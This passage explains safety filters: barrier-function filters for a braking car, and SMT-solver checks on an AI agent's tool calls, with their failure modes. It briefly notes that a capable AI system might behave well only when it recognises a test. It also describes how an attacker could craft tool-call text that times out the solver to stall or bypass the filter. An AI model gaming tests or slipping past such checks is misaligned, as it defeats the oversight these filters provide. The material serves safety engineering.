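$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

is the length of road that would be left over. The safe set contains the states with $h\ge 0$. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the obstacle, $h$ is 35. At 20 metres it is −5, and no command can prevent the crash.

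The filter controls the acceleration $u$, which is negative when the car brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed changes at the rate $u$, so

$$\dot h=-v-\frac{vu}{a}=-v\left(1+\frac{u}{a}\right).$$

Full braking, $u=-a$, makes this zero because the stopping distance then shrinks exactly as fast as the road ahead. Anything gentler makes $h$ fall, which does no harm while $h$ is large. The control barrier condition therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

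$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the obstacle, only slowly closer in, and not at all at $h=0$. For a moving car, the condition becomes $u\le a(\alpha h/v-1)$. The table shows the result at 20 m/s with $\alpha=0.5$ per second.

| Distance | $h$ | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 50 m | Accelerating at up to 2 m/s² |
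| 65 m | 40 m | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
| 45 m | 20 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | Only full braking, 8 m/s² |

With a larger $\alpha$, the filter would leave the neural network alone for longer and then brake more sharply.

Setting $h=d$ would make the filter useless. The distance is shrinking at the rate $v$ at this instant regardless of the pedals, so the command wouldn't appear in the condition.

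Other machines have several inputs and several limits, so the filter finds the closest permitted command by solving a quadratic program:

$$u_{\rm act}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\|u-u_{\rm des}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands that the machine can carry out. Solvers handle such programs quickly when the condition is linear in $u$, as it is for the car. With a single input, the answer is simply the proposed acceleration or the limit in the table, whichever is lower.

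The theorem then has three main premises:

1. The car starts in the safe set, so $h\ge0$ at the beginning.
2. The model is correct, so the real $h$ changes at the calculated rate.
3. The program has a solution in every state of the safe set.

The conclusion is that $h\ge0$ from then on, because a quantity that obeys $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ can't fall faster than an exponential decay. So $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which is never negative. If $h\ge 0$, then $d\ge v^2/(2a)\ge 0$, so the car hasn't passed the obstacle.

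The theorem also needs the filtered command to vary smoothly with the state. This matters when a car has stopped with its bumper just touching the obstacle. Both $v$ and $h$ are then zero, so the condition becomes $0\ge 0$ and permits any command, including full throttle. Designers can avoid the problem by measuring $d$ to a point slightly short of the obstacle.

A real filter also acts at intervals. Hsu and colleagues show that if the filter acts every $\Delta t$ seconds, $\alpha$ has to be less than $1/\Delta t$. At 20 checks a second, the limit is 20, which is easy to satisfy. Their proof doesn't account for how $\dot h$ changes between checks, and they note that practical filters usually compensate by requiring $\dot h$ to exceed a small positive number. With the car's current $h$, that requirement can't be met when full braking only holds $h$ steady, so the designer has to calculate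 $h$ assuming weaker braking than the car really has.

### Weak brakes and late brakes

Suppose the filter is as permissive as the theorem allows and waits until $h$ reaches zero. At 20 m/s, it applies full braking 25 metres from the obstacle, and if the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the car stops just in time.

On a wet road, the same brakes might deliver only 6 m/s². The car then reaches the obstacle at

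$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times6\times25}=10\ \text{m/s}.$$

If the brakes deliver the full 8 m/s² but start to act 0.2 seconds late, the car covers 4 metres at its original speed and has 21 left:

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times8\times21}=8\ \text{m/s}.$$

With both faults, the car hits at about 12 m/s. If it loses a quarter of its braking force alone, it still hits at half its initial speed, even though the sensor was right and the filter calculated correctly. The theorem remains true, but it assumes full braking force.

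A gentler filter can hide the error. With $\alpha=0.5$, the filter starts to restrain a car approaching at 20 m/s when it is 65 metres away, and the car would stop in time even if its brakes could deliver only 6 m/s². The theorem doesn't guarantee this margin, and the margin disappears if a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, which puts the car at $h=0$ immediately. If the pedestrian steps out at 20 metres, the car is already outside the safe set, so the first premise fails and even perfect brakes couldn't stop the car in time.

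The obvious remedy is to build the pessimism into $h$. With a reaction time $\tau$, the definition becomes

$$h=d-v\tau-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $\tau=0.2$ seconds and $a=6$ m/s², the filter applies full braking 37 metres from the obstacle instead of 25. It also does so on dry roads, where the extra 12 metres are unnecessary, so the safer model makes the filter somewhat less transparent to passengers. A careful designer would add more distance, because a car still accelerating during the delay covers slightly more than $v\tau$.

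Hobbs and colleagues generalize this remedy by adding an unknown disturbance $w$ to the equations of motion, assuming it stays within a set $W$, and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every $w$ in $W$. If $W$ has flat sides and corners, like a box, the filter needs to check only the corners. The premise "the model is correct" then becomes "the disturbance stays within $W$", which is much easier to satisfy but can still be false, for example on ice, where braking may drop to 1 m/s² and the car then needs 200 metres to stop.

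A designer could keep enlarging $W$ until the model allows any next state at all, an extreme case that Hsu and colleagues describe. That model is always true, but no filter could use it to approve a command. The designer therefore has to choose which conditions the guarantee will cover and keep the car off the road in all others. The self-driving industry calls the covered conditions the operational design domain.

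### When no command satisfies the condition

At $h=0$, the barrier condition requires braking of 8 m/s². If the program also includes the true limit of the worn brakes, 6 m/s², the two constraints contradict each other and the program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

If the program doesn't contain the true limit, the contradiction comes a moment later. The filter commands braking of 8 m/s² and gets 6. After half a second, the car is doing 17 m/s with less than 16 metres to go, $h$ has dropped to −2.3, and the condition now requires 8.5 m/s², which is more than even the assumed brakes could deliver. The solver returns no answer, and the car does whatever the programmer chose for that case. Braking as hard as possible is the sensible choice here, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend always having a backup controller ready, but the theorem doesn't cover the result.

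A filter that enforces more than one limit can become infeasible even if the brakes work perfectly. Suppose a lorry is following closely, and a second barrier condition limits the car's braking to 3 m/s² to keep the lorry from hitting it. If avoiding the obstacle ahead requires braking at 4 m/s², no command satisfies both conditions, although the car could satisfy either one alone.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, found a way to detect such conflicts in advance. They noticed that several limits often act on the same combination of inputs, as the obstacle and the lorry both act on the car's acceleration. Each limit then amounts to a lower or an upper bound on a single number. Let $\underline{s}$ be the largest of the lower bounds and $\overline{s}$ the smallest of the upper bounds, and let $\underline{z}$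 and $\overline{z}$ be the least and the most that the machine can deliver. The program has a solution exactly when

$$\max(\underline{s},\underline{z})\le\min(\overline{s},\overline{z}).$$

With several independent combinations of inputs, the test has to succeed for each, and the machine must be able to set them independently.

The theorem's third premise covers every state in the safe set, so passing this test in one state doesn't establish it. For systems with linear equations and linear limits, Mousavi and colleagues provide a second test that checks a whole region at once by solving a linear program offline. The same calculation can choose the numbers that play the role of $\alpha$. When no choice works, the conflict lies in the limits or the hardware, and tuning won't remove it.

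The car's $h$ contains $v^2$, so the regional test doesn't cover it, although the test with the bounds still works one state at a time. Both tests also assume that the machine's limits were entered correctly. If a designer enters 8 m/s² for brakes that deliver 6, the certificate will apply to a car with stronger brakes than the real one.

### Slack variables

Many engineers avoid infeasibility by letting the filter break the condition at a price. They add a slack variable $\delta\ge0$ and solve

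$$\min_{u\in U,\ \delta\ge0}\ \|u-u_{\rm des}\|^2+p\,\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\alpha h-\delta,$$

where $p$ sets how heavily the program penalises the slack. This program always has a solution, since a large enough $\delta$ satisfies the condition for any command. But the proof relied on $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, and that inequality no longer holds whenever $\delta$ is above zero. For the car with worn brakes at $h=0$, the program needs a $\delta$ of at least 5 m/s. It duly returns an answer, and the car still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

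Slack can also weaken a filter when the strict constraint could have been met without it. With a squared penalty, the optimal solution includes some slack whenever the filter intervenes. Suppose the brakes are perfect, the car is at $h=0$ and 20 m/s, and the network's command would hold its speed. The strict program brakes at 8 m/s², while the soft one brakes at 6.9 m/s² with $p=1$ and only 3.1 m/s² with $p=0.1$. A very large $p$ brings the braking close to 8 m/s², but no finite $p$ reaches it.

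If someone can prove that the slack never exceeds some value $\bar\delta$, a weaker guarantee still holds, which is that $h$ can't fall below $-\bar\delta/\alpha$. With $\bar\delta=1$ m/s and $\alpha=0.5$, the car could overrun by at most 2 metres, so the designer could set the filter to treat the obstacle as 2 metres closer than it is. Without a bound on the slack, the designer can't know how large to make this margin.

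Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, designed a filter for power grids that adjusts the set points of generator controls to keep the grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of normal and its voltages within 5%. Their program includes slack, and they bounded how much the slack and the gaps between checks can reduce safety. They also verified the filtered grid offline by calculating a set that contains every state it could reach under a stated range of disturbances. If that whole set is within the limits, the grid will stay within them under those disturbances, however much slack the filter uses. They did this for two standard test networks, one with 39 connection points. Their analysis covers only smooth operation, so it leaves out the hard limiters and sudden switches in real grid equipment.

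### Variables that the condition ignores

A filter can keep $h$ positive at all times and still damage the machine. For example, if a robot balancing on two wheels tips towards a nearby wall, it has to drive its wheels towards the wall to get them back under its body. A filter whose $h$ measures only the distance from the wheels to the wall could block that movement, and the robot would fall over even though $h$ stayed positive.

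Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of failure in *When are safety filters safe?* They separate $h$ and its rates of change from the rest of the system's state, which they call the internal state. The barrier theorem gives no guarantee about the internal state. They show that a filter can make this state grow without limit, even in a system that would have behaved well without the filter.

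Choi and colleagues also give conditions that prevent this. The filter can push $h$ up but never has to push it down. Roughly, a controller must be able to steady the internal state using only upward pushes on $h$. The robot fails this condition when it tips towards the wall. If the condition holds, along with further requirements such as a large enough $\alpha$, the whole state stays bounded. They conclude that naive barrier filters can be dangerous, and that designers should consider the internal state together with the safety limit.

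The specification didn't require the robot to stay upright, so one could call the fall a fault in the specification. But adding that requirement brings back the problem of the lorry, because near the wall the robot may have no command that both keeps it upright and avoids a collision.

### The fallback as a premise

For the car, $h$ is the road left after full braking, so the safe set already assumes full braking as a fallback. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on a fallback, including filters that only slightly adjust the proposed command. In a barrier filter, the fallback is the command that raises $h$ fastest.

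The filter renews the guarantee each time it approves a command. At the start, the fallback could keep the car safe. The filter lets a command through only if the fallback could still do so afterwards. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which the previous check has shown to work. If the fallback doesn't work as assumed, every earlier approval was mistaken, and because the filter may never use the fallback, nobody may find out until the car needs it.

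The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex main controller, a simple backup controller, and a switch between them. One version calculates the safe set in advance, but Hsu and colleagues say that the standard method for finding the largest one is limited to about six continuous variables. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller while the machine runs:

1. Predict the state after one step of the proposed command.
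2. From there, simulate the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. Accept the command if every simulated state obeys the rule and the last one lies in a backup set, a small set of states in which the backup controller can stay forever.
4. Otherwise, switch to the backup controller.

For the car, the backup set could be all states in which it is stopped short of the obstacle. A short simulation can then replace an endless one, because a stopped car stays where it is.

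The simulation is only as accurate as its model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they go. A larger backup set shortens the simulation but is harder to find. The simulation also checks the rule only at a series of moments, so in principle the machine could break it between two checks and be back within it by the second. Finer steps or an extra margin can prevent this.

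The backup controller doesn't have to be reliable, because if it fails to find a safe manoeuvre in one cycle, the machine can carry on with the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore propose the fallback, as long as a trustworthy simulation checks it. But the old manoeuvre stays safe only while the world develops as the simulation predicted. A pedestrian who unexpectedly steps out after the check invalidates both the stored plan and the current one.

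A fallback that prevents one accident can cause another. The designers of Auto GCAS, the system that pulled the unconscious F-16 pilot out of a dive, had to prevent it from starting a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft was flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. If an aircraft has several fallbacks, somebody must decide which takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft avoiding the ground might cross into forbidden airspace. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

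### Machines that can't stop

A car or a hovering drone can usually stop, and standing still is an easy state to reason about. A fixed-wing aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, so its designers can instead use a circular holding pattern, in airspace known to be clear, as the backup set. The filter accepts a command only if the aircraft could still reach such a circle afterwards.

Hobbs and colleagues work through an example in which a spacecraft approaching a satellite has to stay at least half a kilometre away. At certain combinations of position and velocity, the spacecraft will coast around the satellite in an ellipse with its engines off. If the ellipse stays outside the half-kilometre limit, it can serve as a fallback that uses no fuel.

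That holds exactly only in the equations, because being on the ellipse requires an exact relation between position and velocity, and the smallest disturbance breaks it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a controller that steers the craft back whenever it drifts. This uses fuel, as does keeping the aeroplane circling. "Safe from then on" therefore often means safe until the fuel runs out, and the designer has to plan for what happens before that.

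Some systems have no fallback even as safe as an aircraft's holding pattern. An operator can't make a power grid safe by switching it off, because a blackout is the failure the filter is meant to prevent. Full braking is a doubtful fallback for a car on a busy motorway. It avoids the obstacle ahead but leaves the car stopped in front of other traffic, and the equations that describe the car's motion don't account for the drivers behind.

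### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The car's guarantee rests on equations for its motion, a rule about distance, and a proof that connects them. In 2024, researchers proposed basing the safety of advanced AI on the same three elements, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". A world model would describe mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would produce a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

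The proposal's main argument is that testing can't rule out enough, because an attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. But a proof covers every input that the model describes. Supporters have suggested requiring proof, for drones and for machines that make DNA, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

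The most direct objection comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. The speaker would prefer that people work directly on what could go wrong.

Moving the problem helps a great deal with the car. Nobody knows how to tell whether the neural network drives safely, but a mechanic with a test track can find out in an afternoon whether the brakes deliver 6 m/s². For DNA, the new question is as hard as the old one. To prove that a sequence is harmless, the model would have to predict the sequence's effects inside a human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was an achievement, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells,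 nearly all of them more complicated.

Critics also point out that existing proofs cover little. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped steer the landing. Their results applied to the computer's logic and did not show whether the landing would succeed.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, also criticizes the specification and the verifier. Young argues that there are limits in principle to defining correct behaviour through software, data and rules, and reports a proof that when a system has to verify the meaning of its own output, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of that kind in reasonable time. This obstacle is weaker than it may sound, because solvers can handle many NP-complete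 problems that come up in practice, and a filter like the car's doesn't have to verify itself. Young proposes limiting AI systems by physical means instead. A car physically limited to walking pace, for instance, needs a much less accurate model of its brakes.

One reply from supporters of guaranteed safe AI is that engineers can design systems so that verification is feasible, rather than having to verify whatever system they are handed. The car shows that this works. Its designer chose a fallback simple enough to describe in one line, and nobody analysed the neural network.

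They also reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, so precise models are possible in principle. This is less convincing. The crash at 10 m/s happened because the filter lacked a fact about one road on one wet morning, and that fact can't be derived from the laws of physics alone.

The best reply is that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it errs on the safe side. The filter that assumed 6 m/s² was wrong for every dry road and still prevented the crash. A DNA machine could similarly be limited to sequences that biologists consider harmless. It would then refuse most new research, just as a car that always allowed for ice would be needlessly slow in summer. How much usefulness people will give up for such a guarantee depends on the system. Allowing for other people's behavior reduces usefulness especially sharply. Hsu and colleagues note that robots that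 assume the worst of everyone nearby tend to freeze, and that most methods for relaxing this assumption lose the permanent guarantee unless they assume something else about how people behave.

The grid filter by Albustami and colleagues shows how far the idea had come by 2026 in one favourable case. It has all three ingredients: the grid's equations, limits on frequency and voltage, and a verified set of reachable states. The case is favourable because engineers have had equations for power grids for decades and the limits are plain numbers. No comparable equations or limits exist for how a person behaves after reading a chatbot's answer.

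Auto GCAS suggests that an imperfect model can still be well worth having. On the F-16, it predicts a single recovery manoeuvre, which always includes a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%, which falls well short of a proof that the aircraft will never hit the ground. Test pilots trusted the system more once they knew the figure.

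## The solver's answer and how far to trust it

A filter with the right rule, true facts and an accurate model of the world can still let harm through if the program that does its calculations returns a wrong answer. Agent-C runs the SMT solver Z3 before every tool call, and the filter on the braking car may solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Premise P5 is that these programs answer correctly and in time.

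### Which wrong answer lets harm through

When an SMT solver answers "sat", it can usually supply an assignment, meaning a set of values that makes the formula true. "Unsat" means that no such values exist, and "unknown" means that the solver stopped without determining whether they do.

Suppose a customer paid \$100 for a coat and has already had \$50 back, and the agent proposes to refund another \$60. Let $p$ be the price, $e$ the earlier refund and $r$ the proposed one. A developer can use a solver to enforce the rule $r+e\le p$ in two ways. A compliance query looks for a way to obey the rule:

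$$p=100\,\land\,e=50\,\land\,r=60\,\land\,r+e\le p.$$

A violation query looks for a way to break it:

$$p=100\,\land\,e=50\,\land\,r=60\,\land\,r+e>p.$$

The two refunds add up to \$110, so a correct solver returns "unsat" for the compliance query and "sat" for the violation query. Either answer is enough to block the refund.

| Query | Correct answer here | The filter allows the call on | Error that lets harm through |
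|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | unsat | sat | False "sat" |
| Violation | sat | unsat | False "unsat" |

The opposite error in each row only blocks a legitimate refund. Agent-C uses compliance queries. Amazon's ARc in effect uses violation queries, since a conclusion follows from a policy exactly when no counterexample exists. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which verifies barrier functions for physical machines before anyone relies on them, also uses violation queries.

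The choice of query matters even with a perfect solver. Suppose the earlier \$50 refund is still pending, so $e$ could be 0 or 50. Both formulas then have solutions, so the compliance query allows the new refund and the violation query blocks it. The violation query is safer, but it doesn't work for rules about future calls, because almost any unfinished session could still break them.

Contradictory facts are a hazard for violation queries. If one database table gives the coat's price as \$100, another gives it as \$90, and the formula includes both, no values can satisfy the formula. The solver correctly returns "unsat" for a refund of any size, and the filter allows the refund. Developers can prevent this by first checking that the facts are satisfiable on their own. In the same situation, a compliance query would block every refund, so people would notice the problem.

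### When the solver gives no answer

Solvers can also time out, crash or return "unknown", and the filter must still block or allow the proposed action. Blocking it preserves soundness but sacrifices transparency, and allowing it does the reverse. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which discards a call on any answer except "sat".

The possibility of an attack strengthens the case for blocking a tool call when the solver times out. The model writes the text in the call's arguments, so someone who can influence the model may find text that makes the solver exceed its time limit. The attacker could then stop the agent from working if the filter blocks calls on a timeout, or bypass the filter if it allows them.

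When the action can wait, the filter can pass the problem to a slower method or to a person. LLM2Cert gives its solvers 30 seconds for each condition, then has a language model try to prove the condition in Lean, which checks the proof. A refund can wait for that, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels a metre every twentieth of a second while the solver runs. A car's filter needs a deadline after which it brakes, and the stopping distance it uses must include the distance the car travels while the filter waits.

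### How often solvers are wrong

Most of what is known about solver errors comes from fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4 write programs that generate formula fragments. Their fuzzer inserted these fragments into existing formulas and compared the answers from Z3 and cvc5, another widely used SMT solver. Of the 45 bugs they reported, the solvers' developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 by the time of the paper. The other two reports were duplicates.

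| Kind of bug | Z3 | cvc5 | Consequence for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 | No answer |
| "Sat" is right but the assignment is wrong | 4 | 2 | Harmful only if the filter uses the values |
| Wrong "sat" or "unsat" | 3 | 1 | Can let a violation through |

The four bugs in the last row are the serious ones. The published counts don't separate false "sat" answers from false "unsat" answers, so they don't show which kind of filter was more exposed.

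Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. Most of the others affected only development versions, and a developer said one of them was introduced in their last patch. A filter built on a stable release would have avoided most of these bugs.

Maltsis and Winterer (2026) ran their fuzzer, Typos, for six months on 27 programs, including compilers and databases. Z3 and cvc5 accounted for 40 of the 135 bugs they reported, with 20 each, more than any other program in the test. In one case, Z3 had to determine whether there are integers $a$ and $b$ such that

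$$12=b\cdot\frac{a}{0.57936}.$$

Multiplying out gives $ab=6.95232$, and the product of two integers can't be a fraction, so the right answer is "unsat". But Z3 returned "sat" with an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. Its developers soon fixed the bug, but an error like this would make a filter with compliance queries approve a forbidden call.

### Would a filter run into these bugs?

One can object that fuzzers are designed to produce odd formulas. The formula that Z3 got wrong combined integer unknowns with a cosine, and no refund policy contains a cosine. Sun and colleagues started from formulas that had triggered bugs before, yet only 727 of about ten million test formulas, or roughly one in 14,000, triggered a bug. Eleven of their bugs involved features new or specific to one solver, such as arithmetic in finite fields, which a filter can do without. A shop's formulas also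 look much the same from one call to the next, so ordinary testing would probably expose an error in a common pattern.

The objection is mostly right, but it doesn't remove the risk. Agent-C's formulas combine strings, numbers and quantifiers (phrases such as "for every position in the session"), and bugs can come from combinations. One cvc5 bug appeared only when the formula contained a quantifier, even though the quantifier was unrelated to the part that went wrong. The rules determine a formula's structure, but an attacker may be able to choose some of its strings. In 24-hour runs on the solvers' default settings, the fuzzers that Sun and colleagues compared usually exercised less than half of the solvers' code.

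Neither study used formulas from a working filter, so these results don't give an error rate for filters, though that rate is probably very low. A shop is much more likely to lose money through a badly written rule, such as the gift-card formula, than through a bug in Z3.

A simple precaution is to run two solvers and allow the action only if they agree. Sun and colleagues found wrong solver answers by looking for disagreements between solvers or between versions of the same solver, so this precaution should catch many such errors. It can't catch an error that both solvers make, and neither can a fuzzer that only compares solvers' answers.

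### Checking a "sat" answer

Checking the answer itself is better. If the solver returns "sat", a small program can substitute the assignment into the formula and evaluate it. Any pair of integers that Z3 returned for the cosine formula would have failed this check, because two integers can't have a product of 6.95232.

Quantifiers make a satisfying assignment harder to check. A program can't test a claim about every whole number by trying them all, and in general, checking an assignment for a quantified formula can be as difficult as the original problem. But Agent-C's formulas require every session to end, so a satisfying assignment describes a finite list of calls, made up of the real ones so far and some invented ones that complete the session. A short, ordinary program could go through that list and test each rule, much as Soteria's monitor tests the real record. The filter would then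 depend on that program instead of on Z3's "sat". This method wouldn't work for a rule that quantified over an unlimited set of other things, such as all possible customers.

Z3 and cvc5 both have a setting that makes them check their own assignments, and Sun and colleagues switched it on for their tests. The check can reject a correct assignment, as it did in the cvc5 bug with the irrelevant quantifier, where the solver couldn't evaluate one term. If a filter allows calls on "sat", this mistake only blocks a harmless call.

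### Checking an "unsat" answer

An "unsat" answer means that no values satisfy the constraints, so there are none to substitute and the evidence has to be a proof. The proof for the refund is short. The sum $r+e$ is 110, the rule requires it to be at most $p$, $p$ is 100, and 110 is not at most 100. A solver that produces certificates writes out such steps, naming the inference rule and the earlier steps that each one uses. A checker only has to confirm the steps, without searching for anything, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

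In *LEAN-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) translate cvc5's proofs step by step into Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every Lean proof, then verifies the result. They tested this method on problems from the annual SMT solver competition and compared it with Ethos, a faster checker written in C++.

| Checker | Proofs from cvc5 | Verified | Verified with no gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
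| Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 (71%) | 14,099 (65%) |
| Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 (98%) | 18,018 (84%) |

The gaps are steps that cvc5 did not justify. Both checkers verify all the other steps, but a gap could contain a mistake, so a cautious filter should use the last column.

A proof that Lean-SMT can't verify may still be correct, because the tool supports only about 200 of the more than 662 rules that cvc5's proofs can use. It also doesn't yet cover strings, which excludes the gift-card formula because that formula searches an identifier for certain letters. Lean-SMT works only with cvc5, so Agent-C would have to change solvers to use it. Agent-C would gain little even then, because it allows a call when the solver returns "sat", and a proof of "unsat" would only confirm that it was right to refuse one. Proofs of "unsat" are much more useful to a filter that uses violation queries.

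### What remains trusted

A certificate replaces the solver with the checker in the trusted base. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) calls a part trusted if a fault in it could produce a false theorem. He calls a part adversarial if a fault could only make the check fail, because even a malicious version of it would be harmless.

Szeider's tool turns certificates from SAT solvers, which handle formulas with only true-or-false variables, into Lean theorems. The solver and the certificate are both treated as adversarial. The trusted parts are Lean's kernel with its standard axioms, the compiler and runtime (because the checker runs as compiled code), and the code that reads the certificate. Lean-SMT relies on the kernel but not on the compiled code. Ethos has a larger trusted base, which includes a written description of cvc5's proof rules. An error in that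 description could let a bad proof through.

Checkers do have bugs. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) studied certificates for a related task, counting the solutions of a formula. An existing unverified checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates, and changing one line of its code fixed the problem. Another checker had a correctness proof in Lean, but the proof relied on two unproved lemmas until Fichte and Szeider removed that dependence.

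The encoding, which turns the original question into a formula, is easy to overlook. Szeider points out that if it is wrong, the result can be a true theorem about the wrong formula. Mohamed and colleagues had to deal with a subtle mismatch, since SMT solvers assume that every type of object has at least one member and Lean doesn't. From "every refund has a receipt", a solver may conclude that some refund has a receipt, which is false if there are no refunds. In Lean-SMT, a proof that depends on this assumption fails if Lean can't confirm that the type has a member.

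Szeider recommends writing the encoding in Lean as well and proving that "unsat" implies the intended statement. For a filter, such a proof could show that the formula sent to the solver expresses the specification. Premise P2, that the specification expresses the shop's policy, would remain an assumption that no certificate covers.

### Is checking fast enough for every action?

Replaying the solver's proofs would often be fast enough for a language-model agent. On a set of problems from mathematics and program verification, Lean-SMT replayed 98% of the proofs in under a second and the rest in under five. Agent-C can already add minutes to a task, so another second per call would hardly matter. Ethos is faster than Lean-SMT, but by less than a factor of ten on most problems.

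Difficult formulas can have enormous certificates. For one problem in geometry, Szeider's tool checked 174 terabytes while the solver was still running, so that nobody had to store them. A formula about one refund should have a tiny certificate, but one about a long session with many quantifiers could have a much larger one.

A car that checks its commands 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds for each check, which is too short for a method that sometimes takes seconds. Its designers can verify the barrier function once, before the car leaves the factory, so that the car only has to do simple arithmetic while driving.

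### Proofs that break after irrelevant edits

A solver whose answers are always correct can still fail unpredictably to give one. Renaming a variable or reordering the conditions doesn't change what a formula means, but it can make the solver time out on a formula it had solved quickly, a problem researchers call instability.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 variants of formulas from program analysis and a solver competition, where the variants of a formula differed only in the order of its conditions. They called a formula unstable if the standard deviation of its solving times was at least as large as their average, or if only some of its variants timed out after 20 minutes, and they used statistical tests to exclude borderline cases. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen formulas were unstable,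 depending on the solver and the source. Among formulas chosen for their difficulty, 1% to 29% were unstable. Some formulas took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in another.

With Agent-C's two-minute limit, the filter would refuse a request with a formula like that in one order and approve it in the other. The customer would see the agent grant a refund on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. As long as the filter blocks on timeouts, it is still sound, but its decisions are less transparent.

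One cause lies in how solvers handle quantifiers. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, illustrate it with a function $f$ for which

$$\forall x:\ f(x+1)>f(x),\qquad f(0)>0,\qquad f(3)<0.$$

These conditions contradict each other, because setting $x$ to 0, 1 and 2 gives $f(3)>f(2)>f(1)>f(0)>0$. The solver has to find those three values, and on other formulas it could keep trying values forever. Z3 therefore tracks how many steps each new term is from the original formula, and stops at a limit. A limit of three steps is just enough for this proof, because $f(1)$ is one step away, $f(2)$ is two, and setting $x$ to 2 is the third.

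Cebeci and colleagues then add another condition that also produces $f(2)$ but counts as three steps. If Z3 reaches $f(2)$ through this condition, it records $f(2)$ as three steps away. Using $x=2$ would then be a fourth step, so Z3 stops and returns "unknown". If Z3 takes the shorter route, it returns "unsat". The route depends on the order in which Z3 explores the problem, and irrelevant edits can change that order.

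Their remedy keeps track of the shortest route to each term, and Z3 has included it since version 5.0. They tested it on 55 formulas from a collection of unstable ones, mostly from program verification, with 100 variants of each. Before the change, 27 formulas came out "unsat" in some variants and "unknown" in others. Afterwards, only 4 did. Timeouts barely changed, falling from 1,813 to 1,779 of the 5,500 runs.

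This instability matters most for violation queries, where "unsat" allows the action and "unknown" blocks it, whereas a compliance query blocks the action on either answer. The instability could also affect Soteria, whose verifier, Dafny, depends on an SMT solver. A sound plan might fail verification because of how the model wrote it.

Instability causes trouble before deployment too. In a career retrospective, Donaldson (2026) cites reports from Amazon Web Services that previously verified code stopped verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits. One affected project was a verified authorisation engine, which has much the same job as a filter. Its engineers reported that the problem got worse as the code grew and eventually delayed deployments. The old proofs were still valid, but the team couldn't release a new version until the solver accepted the new ones.

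*Sundance* (2026), which presents a small solver for program verification, concludes that no existing technique fully solves the problem. It suggests that developers of a verification tool could keep their own version of a small solver and decide when it changes. Filter developers can do something similar by staying on one release of Z3. That removes one source of surprises, but the release's undiscovered bugs remain, and the developers have to watch for fixes to bugs that others find.

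### Approximate answers

Some formulas about physical machines contain cosines or other functions that are hard to reason about exactly. The solver dReal handles them with a tolerance, $\delta$. If it answers "unsat", the formula has no solution. Its other answer, "δ-sat", means only that the formula has a solution once every condition is loosened by $\delta$, so the original formula may not have one.

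This suits violation queries, in which the filter grants approval when the solver returns "unsat". Cao and colleagues treat "δ-sat" as inconclusive. A filter that accepted "δ-sat" as "sat" on a compliance query would be unsound.

For the braking car, dReal can return "δ-sat" however small $\delta$ is. Here $h$ is the road left over after full braking and must not become negative. At $h=0$, full braking keeps $h$ constant, so $\dot h=0$. No state satisfies the violation query, which requires $h=0$ and $\dot h<0$ under full braking. But if dReal loosens the condition to $\dot h<\delta$, every state with $h=0$ satisfies it.

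A safety margin helps. If the designer calculates $h$ for brakes that deliver 6 m/s² and the real ones deliver 8, full braking makes $h$ rise at $v/3$, or 6.7 metres per second when the car is doing 20, which no sensible $\delta$ could obscure. But the rate shrinks to zero as the car stops, so the difficulty returns at very low speeds. Cao and colleagues note that other verification work usually handles this by leaving a small region around the machine's resting point out of the proof. They object that this proves something slightly different from what the designer wanted.

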